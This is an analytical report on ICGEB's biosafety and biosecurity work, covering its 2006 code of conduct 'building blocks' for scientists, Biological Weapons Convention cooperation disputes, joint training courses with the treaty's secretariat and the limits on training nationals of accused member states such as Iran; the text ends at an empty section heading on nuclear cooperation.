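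In February 2025 the centre sent a delegation to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Jenny Molloy, its head of biomanufacturing, co-chaired discussions on how different communities see the future of biotechnology, and Lawrence Banks, the Director-General, took part in them. Felix Moronta of the Regulatory Science Group joined the discussions on using engineered organisms outside the laboratory, for purposes such as conservation and public health. By ICGEB's count, 16 of its Member States were represented. Few women attended the 1975 conference, and almost everyone there was white, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books by a historian who attended the anniversary.

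The discussions led to 27 "entreaties", or appeals for action, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They have no more legal force than the code of 1991. Before the meeting, an article on the campaigning website GMWatch had asked whether the programme would encourage or suppress concern about conflicts of interest among scientists who are also entrepreneurs. The organisers did let critics attend. Naomi Kosmehl of Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against genetically modified seed, received a grant to take part as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders" (Kosmehl, 2025).

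### Should a promoter of biotechnology train its regulators?

Critics can make a similar complaint about ICGEB, which exists to spread biotechnology and also develops and licenses it. At Ca' Tron it planned to create modified crops at the same station where it taught officials to judge them. Its entry in the UN database describes the purpose of good regulation as "to facilitate the use and trade of modern biotechnology products", and presents the variety of national rules as an obstacle to innovators. Officials trained by such a body may come to see delay as the main danger. Such suspicions were already present in 1986, when UNIDO observed that some people thought scientists had written the rules of the 1970s to protect their own interests, while many scientists thought the rules served only to appease a vocal few.

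The usual reply is that only people who practise genetic engineering can teach others to assess it. To check the dossier for the borer-resistant rice, an official has to know how many copies of the gene the plant should contain, how to detect a stray fragment, and how to judge whether the company compared its rice with a suitable control. In many poor countries, almost everyone who knows these things works in biotechnology. An official without the training would not be more impartial, and would probably have to rely on the applicant's claims.

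A government that distrusts GMOs needs the same skills, since it may have to defend a refusal to an exporter. Alex Owusu-Biney, UNEP's biosafety coordinator for Africa, told Nordling that this training should go ahead "irrespective of the underlying philosophy or position" on GMOs. ICGEB trains the regulators but does not make their decisions, so its role is compatible with the independent review that the 1991 code called for.

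The reply is convincing for the laboratory part of an assessment but less so for the rest. An ecologist or an experienced farmer may know more than a genetic engineer about whether weedy rice will spread along a ditch, because that depends on weeds, insects and farming. A course taught mostly by genetic engineers could therefore be accurate and still give too little time to the harms that matter most.

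The simplest remedy is to have officials learn from people with different views. Some could already do so in 2007, when the Norwegian Institute of Gene Ecology offered a course on the "holistic" assessment of GMOs. ICGEB could also test the objection by giving the same deliberately flawed dossiers to officials it had trained and to officials trained elsewhere, and seeing which flaws each group missed.

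## What has it done about the deliberate misuse of biology?

ICGEB had been teaching safety for ten years before it began to address deliberate misuse. In March 2001 it signed a cooperation agreement with the United Nations that mentioned the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In 2006 its Board approved ethical principles for scientists, and since June 2023 the centre has run short courses with the treaty's Implementation Support Unit (ISU).

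### A request from the United Nations

The 2001 agreement commits neither side to much. Under Article VI.2, which ICGEB quoted in slides from about 2007, the two organisations "may" cooperate on the safe use of genetic engineering and on programmes under the Cartagena Protocol. They may also encourage the exchange of information on peaceful biotechnology "in accordance with the Biological Weapons Convention", a reference that draws more on the convention's promise of exchange than on its ban on biological weapons.

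Under the same heading, the slides list a second task for ICGEB, which was to help the UN Secretariat fulfil a Security Council mandate to reinforce ethical norms and create codes of conduct for scientists. This request almost certainly does not date from March 2001, because its wording closely follows Recommendation 21 of a working group on terrorism that Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. The official record, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 1 August 2002 from the Secretary-General* (2002), dates the group's published report to 6 August 2002.

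According to Rappert's *Towards a Life Sciences Code* (2004), the General Assembly and the Security Council endorsed the recommendation, and the UN sent it to its agencies. ICGEB is not a UN agency, but the 2001 agreement gave the UN an easy way to ask for its help. The UN probably asked between August 2002 and October 2005, when ICGEB's Board first saw a draft. No letter making the request seems to be public.

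Codes were popular at the time because governments could agree on little else. The United States had rejected inspections in 2001, and letters containing anthrax killed five people there that autumn. In November President George W. Bush proposed several measures to strengthen the treaty, most of them national, including a universally recognised code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. A year later the parties agreed to discuss codes in 2005. A code was a much weaker measure than inspections, but it needed no inspectors and threatened no company's secrets, so governments that could not agree on inspections could still agree to discuss it.

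According to the United Nations (2002), the working group wanted codes that would keep defence scientists out of terrorism and "restrict public access to knowledge and expertise" on weapons of mass destruction. ICGEB dropped the second aim and tried instead to make the people who held dangerous knowledge more responsible. Its Statutes require it to publish its research, and it explained in the slides that it did not want scientists to censor themselves.

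### The building blocks

Arturo Falaschi, who had by then stepped down as Director-General, wrote the text with the centre's secretariat. They presented it to the Board in October 2005, and the Board approved it in November 2006. Falaschi and the secretariat called its parts "building blocks" because they expected others to write the codes, at three levels. A universal code would set out principles, national scientific bodies would adapt them, and each research institution would turn them into working rules. They thought it might be impossible to agree on a complete universal code, but that it should be possible to agree on a lowest common denominator.

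The text has five parts:

1. Scientists must stay aware that others could use their results to spread disease or damage the environment.
2. Safe laboratory practice is a moral duty, especially for people who work with dangerous organisms or toxins.
3. Scientists must report suspicions of hostile use, supervisors must make sure that their staff know the principles, and newcomers should take an oath.
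4. The duty to avoid hostile use comes before any other commitment, including professional and military duties.
5. Scientists must learn and teach the laws against biological weapons, and help the public understand that making or using such weapons should be a crime everywhere.

Scientists have a duty to report "any suspicion" about the hostile use of their own research. They should also consider what comes before and after their experiments. For example, one team might study why a virus infects only certain animals, and another might learn to alter the protein responsible. Each project could look harmless to the people doing it, but someone who knew of both might have reason to worry.

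Scientists are to raise their suspicions "at the appropriate level", which the text does not define. In a university, this might be the head of department or a safety committee. Scientists who suspect their own government have nobody obvious to tell, since the ISU has no power to investigate. At a UNESCO meeting on the ethics of science in 1999, the mathematician Michael Atiyah argued that scientists must be able to denounce their colleagues' practices without fear of reprisals, according to Rappert. The building blocks impose a duty to report but do not offer that protection. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the secret Soviet programme Biopreparat, achieved more than years of diplomacy by revealing much of what the programme was doing, but he had to defect to Britain in 1989 to do so.

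The idea of an oath was not new. Carl-Göran Hedén, who led UNIDO's experts in 1981, had published an article in 1968 about an identity card or certificate for scientists. ICGEB's slides reproduce, as an example, a pledge that the Council for Responsible Genetics, an American campaign group, launched in 1989. Signatories promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further the development of chemical and biological warfare agents. The mention of teaching makes the pledge unusually relevant to a training centre. But people who take care not to ask can still keep the pledge, because it covers only what they do "knowingly". It also opposes any military use of its signatories' research, which would seem to include a vaccine for soldiers, even though the BWC allows one.

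There is no public sign that ICGEB has asked its own fellows to take an oath, although it could do so at almost no cost. An oath might help an honest scientist refuse an improper request, and it would make it harder for anyone to claim they had never heard of the ban, though it would not stop someone determined to lie.

The rule about military duties is the boldest part. The Board represents governments, yet it approved a rule that scientists should disobey orders to work on biological weapons. Egypt and Syria, which had signed the BWC but not ratified it, both had seats. The building blocks go further here than the Statutes, in which members promise nothing about weapons. But the governments gave up very little by approving them, because ICGEB addressed the text to the individual scientist's conscience and stated that it had no legal implications. A biologist court-martialled for following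 it could not use it as a defence.

ICGEB argued for relying on individuals because a life scientist, unlike a nuclear scientist, can follow the whole path from an experiment to its misuse. This is plausible for a small group, in which each member may well understand the whole project, but much less convincing for a large state programme. Biopreparat divided its work among many institutes and gave many employees cover stories, so some probably did not know what they were helping to make.

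### No forbidden experiments and no penalties

Like the BWC, the building blocks rely on whether the intent of the research is acceptable, and they contain no list of forbidden experiments. But a test of intent works badly for the hardest cases. The scientists who made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011 would have passed it, because they wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic in people. The building blocks warn that "personal benign intent does not justify neglect" of possible hostile use, yet they offer scientists no other way to decide when an experiment is too dangerous to do.

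The building blocks also contain no penalties and no procedure for deciding whether someone has broken them. Rappert divides codes into those that state ideals, those that educate, and those that can be enforced. The building blocks state ideals and encourage education. ICGEB left enforceable rules to the institutions that would write the local codes.

Governments had stronger options at the time. On 16 November 2005 the chairman of the BWC's annual meeting circulated ideas from a meeting of experts in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005). The ideas included a named contact for reports, protection for people who made them, a way to determine breaches, and "appropriate sanctions". The document also suggested that codes name risky kinds of work, such as making microbes more virulent or drug-resistant,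 or changing which species they infect.

The synthesis also closely resembles ICGEB's text in its three levels of codes, its appeal to individual consciences, its preference for judging intent, and its use of the phrase "building blocks". ICGEB had presented its draft to its Board a month earlier, so one text probably influenced the other, but the synthesis does not attribute its ideas and it is unclear which came first. That December, 87 parties met and agreed to encourage voluntary codes, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*, but left the details to scientists.

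### Did anyone adopt it?

The InterAcademy Panel, a worldwide network of science academies, published a rival text just before that December meeting. Its five principles were awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight. The statement (IAP 2005) overlaps heavily with the building blocks, and one sentence is almost the same. The academies wrote that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of research. The drafters had very likely read each other's work or drawn on the same source.

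The academies asked less of scientists than ICGEB did. They proposed no oath and did not put conscience above military orders. They told scientists to refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind", a very low standard, since almost any experiment on a dangerous microbe might also help design a treatment. However, 68 national academies endorsed the statement, including those of Italy, India and South Africa, the countries that host ICGEB's laboratories. National academies advise ministers and elect leading scientists as members, so they were better placed than ICGEB to put a code into practice.

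The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines followed in 2021. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023), they grew out of a draft code that China and Pakistan had proposed to the BWC in 2015, and also drew on ethical guidelines for chemists. Scientists from more than 20 countries joined dozens of rounds of discussion, the South China Morning Post reported. The main partners were Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the academies' network, now called the InterAcademy Partnership. Chinese and American experts agreed on the text while their governments were arguing about the origins of Covid-19.

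IAP's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* has ten principles and deals mainly with deliberate misuse. ICGEB had written mostly for individual scientists, but the Tianjin guidelines also address research institutions and governments. This is an improvement, because a university or funder can stop an experiment that a junior researcher would find hard to refuse. The guidelines also cover managing risks throughout a project and publishing its results. They are still voluntary, and only encourage everyone to build parts of them into their own rules.

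There is very little evidence that anyone adopted ICGEB's text. The centre's Decio Ripandelli was still presenting its five parts in Johannesburg on 30 May 2008 (Ripandelli, *Biosecurity and Ethics for Life Scientists*, slides, 2008). Four weeks later, the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, published a survey of new codes, *Developments in Codes of Conduct since 2005* (2008). It covered the academies' statement, a code for microbiologists' societies, and even a Korean code that did not mention biological weapons, but not ICGEB's building blocks. Staff may have regarded them as older work, since a draft existed in 2005. An academic article cited ICGEB's text, but there is no sign that any government, academy or university based a code on it.

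A code of conduct also needed official backing and a body to promote it, and the Dutch code had both. After the 2005 meetings, the Dutch education ministry asked the national academy to write a code, which the academy published in 2007. It covered practical matters such as who could enter laboratories, what to publish, and how to ship materials. UNESCO, by contrast, held consultations in six cities in 2006, after which its Executive Board took note of the results and encouraged more consultation.

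ICGEB did not need anyone else's permission to use the code in its own laboratories and grants. The chairman's synthesis had suggested making codes a condition of contracts and project approvals. ICGEB funds dozens of projects in its Member States at any time, and it could have tested whether the text was useful in practice by asking each grant holder's institute to adopt local rules based on the building blocks.

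### What does Article X oblige anyone to do?

ICGEB wanted its code to be compatible with Article X, the BWC's promise of exchange for peaceful purposes. Governments disagree about how much that promise requires.

The Soviet Union and its allies introduced the idea into the draft treaty in 1971, in language similar to that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had entered into force the year before. Non-aligned countries added a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biology. The proposal met little resistance, and in the treaty's early years governments paid more attention to disarmament than to cooperation. Since the 1980s, the Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, has increasingly treated Article X as an obligation to actively help its members in return for their renouncing biological weapons.

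Western governments more often treat the BWC as a disarmament treaty. Many of them want cooperation to focus on deliberate threats and on the laws that each party must pass to enforce the ban. Some experts go further and argue that Article X was meant only to stop the treaty from obstructing legitimate science. That is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which also obliges parties to cooperate. The article does not say how much cooperation is required, so rich countries that fund some projects and poor countries whose requests remain unanswered can disagree about whether the obligation has been met.

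Export controls cause the sharpest arguments. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, coordinates licences for goods that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela complain that sanctions and similar restrictions breach Article X by keeping medical equipment from them. Supplier governments reply that Article III obliges them to check where such goods are going. In the 1990s some countries wanted to remove all restrictions on trade between parties to the treaty, but countries never adopted the inspection protocol that might have justified this.

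Researchers asked diplomats and other experts about these disputes between June 2024 and January 2025. They invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries, and spoke to 48 people from 26 countries in 35 interviews. Of the 48, 29 worked on or with national delegations, nine came from international organisations and ten were independent. The interviews were anonymous. Four researchers sorted the answers under 67 headings to see which subjects came up most and where groups differed.

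Interviewees were less divided than the public speeches suggest. Most supported export controls, including several from non-aligned countries, and some thought the controls made trade easier by reassuring suppliers. The main complaint was about secrecy, because a laboratory that doesn't know why a supplier refused it cannot correct the problem or challenge the decision. Sanctions were more contentious. They usually exempt medical goods, but a company may decide that a sale to Iran is not worth the paperwork or the risk to its reputation. Statistics on refused licences miss these lost sales because the company never applied for a licence.

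These findings may overstate the agreement. Thirteen delegations declined to take part, and diplomats who will speak privately to researchers may be more moderate than their colleagues. The researchers did not claim their sample represented all the parties. Their evidence on the treaty's database is harder to dispute. Since 2011, states have been able to use the database to request or offer help. It held 76 requests but only 30 offers, and no interviewee could name a partnership that had resulted from it. Countries tended to ask the ISU to find them a partner instead.

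The database's failure is a good argument for an institution like ICGEB. A country that asks for training in virus detection does not have to wait for a matching offer if a laboratory already has the teachers and equipment. ICGEB has made a similar case for itself in legal terms. Its slides show passages of Article X beside the centre's objectives under its Statutes, with the comment that peaceful use and scientific cooperation are "also the mandate of ICGEB". For example, the treaty's passage on exchanging equipment and knowledge appears next to the centre's aims of promoting peaceful uses and strengthening science in developing countries.

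The comparison is fair but incomplete. ICGEB's fellowships, grants and courses are clearly the kind of help that Article X describes. But the rights in Article X belong to parties to the BWC, while most of ICGEB's benefits go to its own Member States, and the two lists of states have never been identical. More importantly, the slides don't make a similar comparison with Articles I and III, which ban biological weapons and helping others to acquire them. ICGEB would have had little to list beside those articles, because its Statutes adopted the treaty's promise of access without the matching prohibition. The building blocks were an attempt to supply part of what was missing.

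### The proposed cooperation mechanism

The BWC's parties may soon have their own body for cooperation. In 2022 they agreed in principle to create a mechanism for Article X and asked a Working Group to settle the details. Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement had long wanted a committee with broad powers. An early version in the 1990s could have prescribed new measures or judged whether states were complying, and other governments resisted giving it those powers.

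Canada and the Philippines, which led the talks on this subject, proposed a compromise in which a steering group of 20 states would manage an assistance programme and a trust fund, with extra staff at the ISU. All parties could raise concerns at a yearly advisory meeting, and the treaty's review conferences would have the final say. Most of the support was for a body that would arrange help but not rule on refused exports or on whether parties had met their obligations.

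The plan came close to approval in December 2024 but failed to win consensus. In practice, BWC decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. In August 2025 the Working Group's Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, put the mechanism into a draft covering all the subjects under negotiation. Combining the subjects lets governments trade concessions, but a dispute over inspections could then delay help on which they largely agree. The parties are due to consider the Working Group's proposals at their review conference in 2027.

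ICGEB sent two virologists to the August 2025 meeting and offered its training programmes to the mechanism, according to ICGEB's *In Geneva to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention*. The offer makes sense for both sides. The steering group would have no laboratories of its own and could use ICGEB's to meet requests, and its money could make ICGEB less dependent on individual donors for this kind of teaching. However, a trust fund that relied on voluntary contributions might have the same few donors.

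### The courses with the treaty's secretariat

The first joint course took place in Trieste in June 2023 with 21 experts, according to *Twenty-one experts from across the globe gather in Trieste* (2023), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which includes the ISU. The table lists this and later joint courses, with "not stated" where the announcements give no figure or donor.

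| Course | Days | Participants | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste, June 2023 | 3 | 21 | Not stated |
| Trieste, March 2024 | 5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cape Town, December 2025 | 5 | Not stated | Norway |
| Trieste, February 2026 | 5 | 18 | Norway and the United Kingdom |
| Trieste, May 2026 | 5 | Not stated | Norway |
| New Delhi, October 2026 | 5 | Not stated | Norway |

Norway has been the most regular donor, and the programme would be in difficulty if Norway lost interest. For the New Delhi course, Norway paid for air fares and a daily allowance, so scientists from poor laboratories could afford to attend. The course was open to people from any country on the official list of aid recipients, according to ICGEB's *Training course on ‘Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity’*. Applicants did not have to come from an ICGEB Member State.

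The courses are for early- and mid-career scientists. Applicants for the New Delhi course had to work in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 or above and have practical experience with PCR. Their employers had to explain in a letter how the training would help the institution and the country, and governments were to send the ISU a diplomatic note naming the people they endorsed. These requirements meant that participants already handled microbes, so they were a sensible audience for teaching about misuse. It also means the courses probably add less to participants' skills than a long fellowship does.

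The February 2026 course had three places for each of the five Central Asian states and Mongolia, or 18 in total, according to ICGEB's *Training course on ‘Pathogen Detection and Biosecurity’*. UNODA's *Training Course on Pathogen Detection and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that 18 people came, but only from Kazakhstan, Mongolia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The organisers seem to have given the places meant for Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan to the other four states.

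After the May 2026 course, the centre stated that its programme on infectious diseases and pandemic preparedness had delivered "more than 5 courses" and trained over 150 people of more than 30 nationalities, in ICGEB's *Advances in Global Pandemic Preparedness* (2026). That total is difficult to match with the joint courses. Five of them had taken place by then, and the two with published figures had 39 participants between them. If the programme consisted only of these five, the other three would have needed an average of:

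(150 − 39) ÷ 3 = 37 participants

The total of 150 is about twice as many as came in February 2026. It may include courses unrelated to the BWC, or it may count lecturers. The announcement of the Cape Town course, for example, gives one list of countries for "experts and participants" together, including Canada, Switzerland and the United States (ICGEB, 2025). The total is therefore best treated as the reach of a wider programme, not as the number of scientists trained under the BWC.

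### How much of a course is about misuse?

In February 2026, three of the six sessions taught methods for finding and identifying microbes. One covered quantitative PCR, which measures how much of a virus's genetic material is in a sample while copying it. Another covered LAMP, which copies the material at one steady temperature and so needs simpler equipment. The third covered sequencing, which reads the order of a microbe's genetic code. A fourth session covered accidents, theft and dual-use research. The other two covered the international response to outbreaks and the links between science and policy.

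By that count, half the sessions were technical and half were about safety or policy, though the sessions may have differed in length. Only one was plainly about misuse, and it also covered accident prevention. Participants also discussed a case of dual-use research and did a tabletop exercise, talking through their decisions in an imaginary outbreak.

TheAmount of attention courses give to security has varied. In 2023, biosecurity and bioethics came at the end of a long list of virology topics. The following March, the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS) and the academies' network ran the first day and a half of a five-day course, with briefings and an exercise on diplomacy and the BWC. The Cape Town course had the most direct teaching on security. Participants learned to assess threats from outsiders and from a laboratory's own staff, such as a researcher with a valid pass who takes a sample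 home, and to place these threats on a grid by likelihood and harm.

Much of the donor-funded work on biological weapons is about PCR, partly because health officials often cannot tell at first whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and they need the same tests in each case. A country that identifies a disease within days can also limit the damage, which makes an attack less attractive. The laboratory sessions also attract working scientists, few of whom would probably travel to Trieste for a week on treaty law. The skills seem to carry little risk, because recognising a virus is very different from making one more dangerous.

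But natural outbreaks are far more common than attacks, and a course can easily become general training in public health. Such training would be worthwhile, and many developing countries would consider it exactly what Article X promised them. It would do much less to prevent a scientist from misusing biology, or to help colleagues notice one who did.

### What can five days change?

In a week-long course, an experienced technician can learn a new test, and someone who has never read the BWC can have it explained. Scientists from neighbouring countries can also meet, and might later call each other about an unusual infection. A week is very unlikely to change the mind of a person who intends harm. If the courses reduce misuse, they probably do so by making other laboratory staff more likely to lock a freezer, question an odd request or report a missing sample.

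The only published measure of their effect seems to be a feedback survey from February 2026. According to UNODA, participants indicated that the course had met its objectives, and they particularly valued the laboratory sessions and the chance to exchange views with others from their region. This feedback is useful for planning the next course, but participants usually rate a free, well-taught course favourably. The survey does not show whether they could recognise a dangerous proposal, or whether anything changed in their laboratories afterwards.

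The centre's experience in the Caribbean gives some reason for caution, since the region still had no fully working safety system after years of short workshops on GMOs. But habits in a single laboratory are easier to change than national law, and the people on these courses can start with their own laboratories. Those who came to Trieste in June 2023 have had more than three years to draw up an inventory of dangerous samples or persuade their institute to review risky projects. The organisers could ask them what they have done.

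Some of what they learned will be of little use unless their governments act. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, but many have laws that cover this only in part. A microbiologist who has taken the course may recognise a warning sign when a colleague at home orders materials with no obvious research use. But without a safety committee, a responsible ministry or legal protection for those who report concerns, the microbiologist may have no clear or safe way to report it.

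## Did it limit who could learn what, and was its training ever misused?

ICGEB accepts applicants from every Member State, including several that other governments have accused of working on biological weapons. Its published rules base selection on nationality and scientific merit and do not mention security. Governments imposed most of the limits on what people could learn or take home.

### Members that others have accused

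The Biological Weapons Convention had 189 parties in November 2026, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Almost all of ICGEB's 69 members are among them. The exceptions appear to be Egypt, Syria, Djibouti and Eritrea.

In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) published its yearly findings on whether other countries were keeping to the treaty. It named four states, three of which belong to ICGEB.

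| State | ICGEB member? | American finding, April 2025 | The state's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Denies it, and in 2022 accused the United States and Ukraine of breaches |
| North Korea | No | Has an offensive programme, in violation of the treaty | Denies it |
| Iran | Yes | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Denies it, most recently in November 2026 |
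| China | Yes | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s and may not have eliminated it; some current military research raises concern | Denies it and says it has always complied |

Russia, China and Iran are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, so ICGEB would still have admitted them if its governors had made the treaty a condition of membership. The rule would have kept out Egypt, Syria, Djibouti and Eritrea, which are not parties.

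Some of the four findings are firmer than others. The State Department wrote that it did not know whether Iran's leaders had ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open, and that it had trouble telling some of Iran's permitted research from work the treaty would prohibit. The United States is also a rival of all four governments, and an earlier accusation it made proved doubtful. In May 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that Cuba, another ICGEB member, had at least a limited offensive research effort. Cuba denied it, and within a few years American intelligence agencies were no longer sure the effort had ever existed.

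Iraq is the clearest case of a member with a biological weapons programme, which it was running while the centre was setting up its first laboratories. In 1991, after losing the Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had done only defensive research, according to *Iraq Biological Overview* by NTI, an American security foundation. It admitted the offensive programme in 1995.

The inspectors' history, published by the UN Security Council (2005), explains how Iraq hid its main production site. No foreign company worked on the site, and other Iraqi organisations signed the contracts for its equipment. This is a serious difficulty for any body that gives grants to civilian institutes, because an institute may be honest about its own work and still have to sign contracts for equipment that someone else will use.

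### Who applied the limits

| Limit | Who applies it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research topics | ICGEB | Teaching in fields its laboratories avoid |
| Fellowship selection | ICGEB and the applicant's government | Weak candidates, and those without endorsement |
| Laboratory access | ICGEB | Untrained or unauthorised work with dangerous microbes |
| Visas and national law | Host governments | Entry to Italy, India or South Africa |
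| Export licences | Supplier governments | Shipments of listed microbes, equipment and some know-how |
| UN sanctions | The Security Council, through governments | Dealings with named countries, people and organisations |
| Resolution 1540 | All governments | Help to terrorists and other non-state groups |

The choice of research topics is probably the centre's most effective limit on what fellows learn, although nobody seems to have designed it as one. Fellows learn what their supervisors work on, which is often crops, heart disease or the manufacture of well-known medicines. This offers less protection in the groups that study dangerous viruses. ICGEB does not seem to publish a procedure for reviewing its projects for possible misuse, or rules on which fellows may enter its level 3 laboratory.

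ICGEB assesses fellowship applicants thoroughly on science, but the documents it requires from doctoral applicants include no security declaration and nothing specifically about military employment. Supervisors may interview candidates and could notice something odd, but they are looking for good researchers.

The required endorsement by the home country's Liaison Officer could serve as a security check on an individual whom the government distrusts, but not on the government itself. A state with a secret weapons programme would endorse its own scientists. The officer may also know very little about the applicant, since nationals who have lived abroad for years can apply, and people with two nationalities qualify if either country is a member.

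Donors sometimes set narrower limits. For example, Russians and Iranians are not eligible for the two-month biosecurity fellowship that Britain supports, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The fellowship is for scientists interested in dual-use research, so a donor might well want to choose which countries are eligible. The restriction does not apply to the centre's main fellowships.

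Host governments could examine trainees more closely when they issue visas, although the Statutes oblige them to let trainees in promptly. Britain has a stricter system, which since 2007 has required many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to obtain a security clearance, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme certificate, before they apply for a visa. A student in Trieste enrolled with Britain's Open University would not normally need one, because they do not have to enter Britain.

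Export controls restrict goods more than teaching. Italy and India belong to the Australia Group, but India joined only in 2018 and South Africa is not a participant. The group's lists also cover technical know-how, but exempt basic research and information that is already public. Most of what ICGEB teaches would fall under one of these exemptions.

UN sanctions have rarely touched biology teaching. In 2006 the Security Council's resolution 1737 called on governments to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or to missiles for nuclear weapons. It did not mention biology. The measure lapsed in January 2016 and returned in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute that it is back in force. The Council went much further with North Korea in 2016, when it told governments to suspend most scientific cooperation but exempted medical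 exchanges. It has never imposed such a suspension on an ICGEB member over biological weapons, although its embargo on Iraq after 1990 restricted almost all trade.

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, applies to every country, including the four ICGEB members outside the BWC. It requires governments to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups and to control the materials that could be used to make them. Italy, India and South Africa must therefore control dangerous microbes on their territory. The resolution does not require anyone to screen students. Because it was written to stop terrorists, it barely addresses scientists who return to government laboratories.

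### The centre's dealings with Iran

ICGEB's closest partner in Iran is the National Institute of Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (NIGEB), an Affiliated Centre near Tehran. NIGEB's director general is also Iran's governor at ICGEB. According to ICGEB, the head of NIGEB's international office is the Liaison Officer who endorses Iranian applications, so NIGEB also chooses which Iranians may compete for ICGEB's money. NIGEB has been on other governments' watch lists.

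Japan listed NIGEB in 2007. In 2008, Britain named it as an organisation of potential concern for buying goods related to weapons of mass destruction, according to Iran Watch's *National Research Center for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, an entry in an American research group's database. Both lists also included the Pasteur Institute of Iran, a medical research institute with departments from rabies to virology, according to Iran Watch's *Pasteur Institute of Iran*.

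These listings are warnings to exporters and fall far short of proof. Britain granted some licences for sales to NIGEB and refused others, so its officials evidently judged each sale separately. Britain withdrew its Iranian list in 2017, according to Iran Watch's *Jaber Ibn Hayan Research Department (JIHRD)*. Governments had refused particular deals before they kept such lists. In 1989, the Netherlands reportedly turned down a request for microbes from another Iranian research organisation with no known link to ICGEB, according to Iran Watch's *Iranian Research Organization for Science and Technology (IROST)*.

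There is no public sign that ICGEB treated Iran differently from other members in response. ICGEB (2017) listed Iran among the countries eligible for its programmes. Semnan University, in Iran, has advertised grants from ICGEB and COMSTECH for women scientists under 45, which also help their institutes create or upgrade research facilities (*International Grant in Biotech and Genetics*). In May 2026, less than three months after the United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign against Iran, the centre named Iran among the countries where industrial projects were using its research, according to WindPress.

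Whether any of this is dangerous depends on what it adds to Iran's existing abilities, and Iran had a large biotechnology sector of its own by then. A Swedish defence research agency, FOI (2003), found that Iranian papers on pathogens and toxins clearly increased between 1992 and 1998, partly because the government was promoting biotechnology. Many diseases common in Iran are caused by microbes that could also serve as weapons, so Iranian doctors have good reason to study them. According to NTI's *Iran Biological Chronology*, American intelligence had concluded that by 2005 Iran could probably produce at least small quantities of biological agents for offensive purposes. One more process for making a medicine would change that very little. The centre's contribution in the 1990s, when Iran had less to build on, is harder to judge because nobody has published a list of the Iranian fellows and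 where they went next.

Recent American reports have mainly raised concerns about universities and research centres linked to Iran's military. *The Threat No One is Talking About in Iran*, a guest commentary published in March 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, alleged that weapons research was also hidden in civilian institutes. *What should be done about Iran's potential secret chemical and biological weapons*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2026, pointed out that without inspections it is difficult to tell which of Iran's universities and companies deserve concern.

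On 18 November 2026 President Donald Trump said there was "indication" that Iran was looking at biological weapons because it could no longer pursue nuclear ones. He gave no evidence (International Business Times, *Trump Claims Iran Is Developing Biological Weapons*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry rejected the claim the next day and compared it to the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran rejects Donald Trump claims of chemical, biological weapons*). Neither government mentioned ICGEB.

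A watch list based on who owns an institute would not be conclusive either. Syria's governor at ICGEB works in the molecular biology department of the country's atomic energy commission, and Pakistan's governor heads a biotechnology institute that its atomic energy commission founded. Such commissions often run ordinary research on crops and health. A link to one may be a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't show what a particular laboratory does.

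### Is there a documented case of misuse?

There is no documented case of an ICGEB trainee, grant or transfer contributing to a weapons programme. Neither the State Department's chapter on biological weapons nor the Bulletin's review of Iran mentions the centre.

The absence of known misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody tracks former trainees to check for it. Weapons programmes are secret, and an inspector who found one could not trace its staff's skills back to training in Trieste.

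A calculation with invented figures shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that three of the centre's former fellows had gone on to help a weapons programme, and that each had a one in ten chance of being publicly exposed. The chance that the public would have heard of none of them is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that there were three such fellows or none should still, after hearing of no cases, put the chance of three at about 42%. Hearing of no cases would be much stronger evidence if exposure were likely. If each fellow had a nine in ten chance of being exposed and there were three of them, the chance of hearing of no cases would be only one in a thousand.

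Civilian training has reached weapons programmes by other routes. Rihab Taha, who helped lead Iraq's biological weapons programme, studied a plant disease for her doctorate at the University of East Anglia in Britain in the early 1980s. An official checking her application would have found nothing alarming in the topic. The world learned about her later career because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, who spent years questioning its scientists. No ICGEB member has since faced comparable scrutiny of its biological research.

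Her case also makes it hard to say what "misuse of training" means. Most of the knowledge a microbiologist needs is general, and Iraq had other scientists and other sources. Even with a full list of the people in a weapons programme, an investigator would struggle to show that one fellowship was decisive.

### What nuclear cooperation shows

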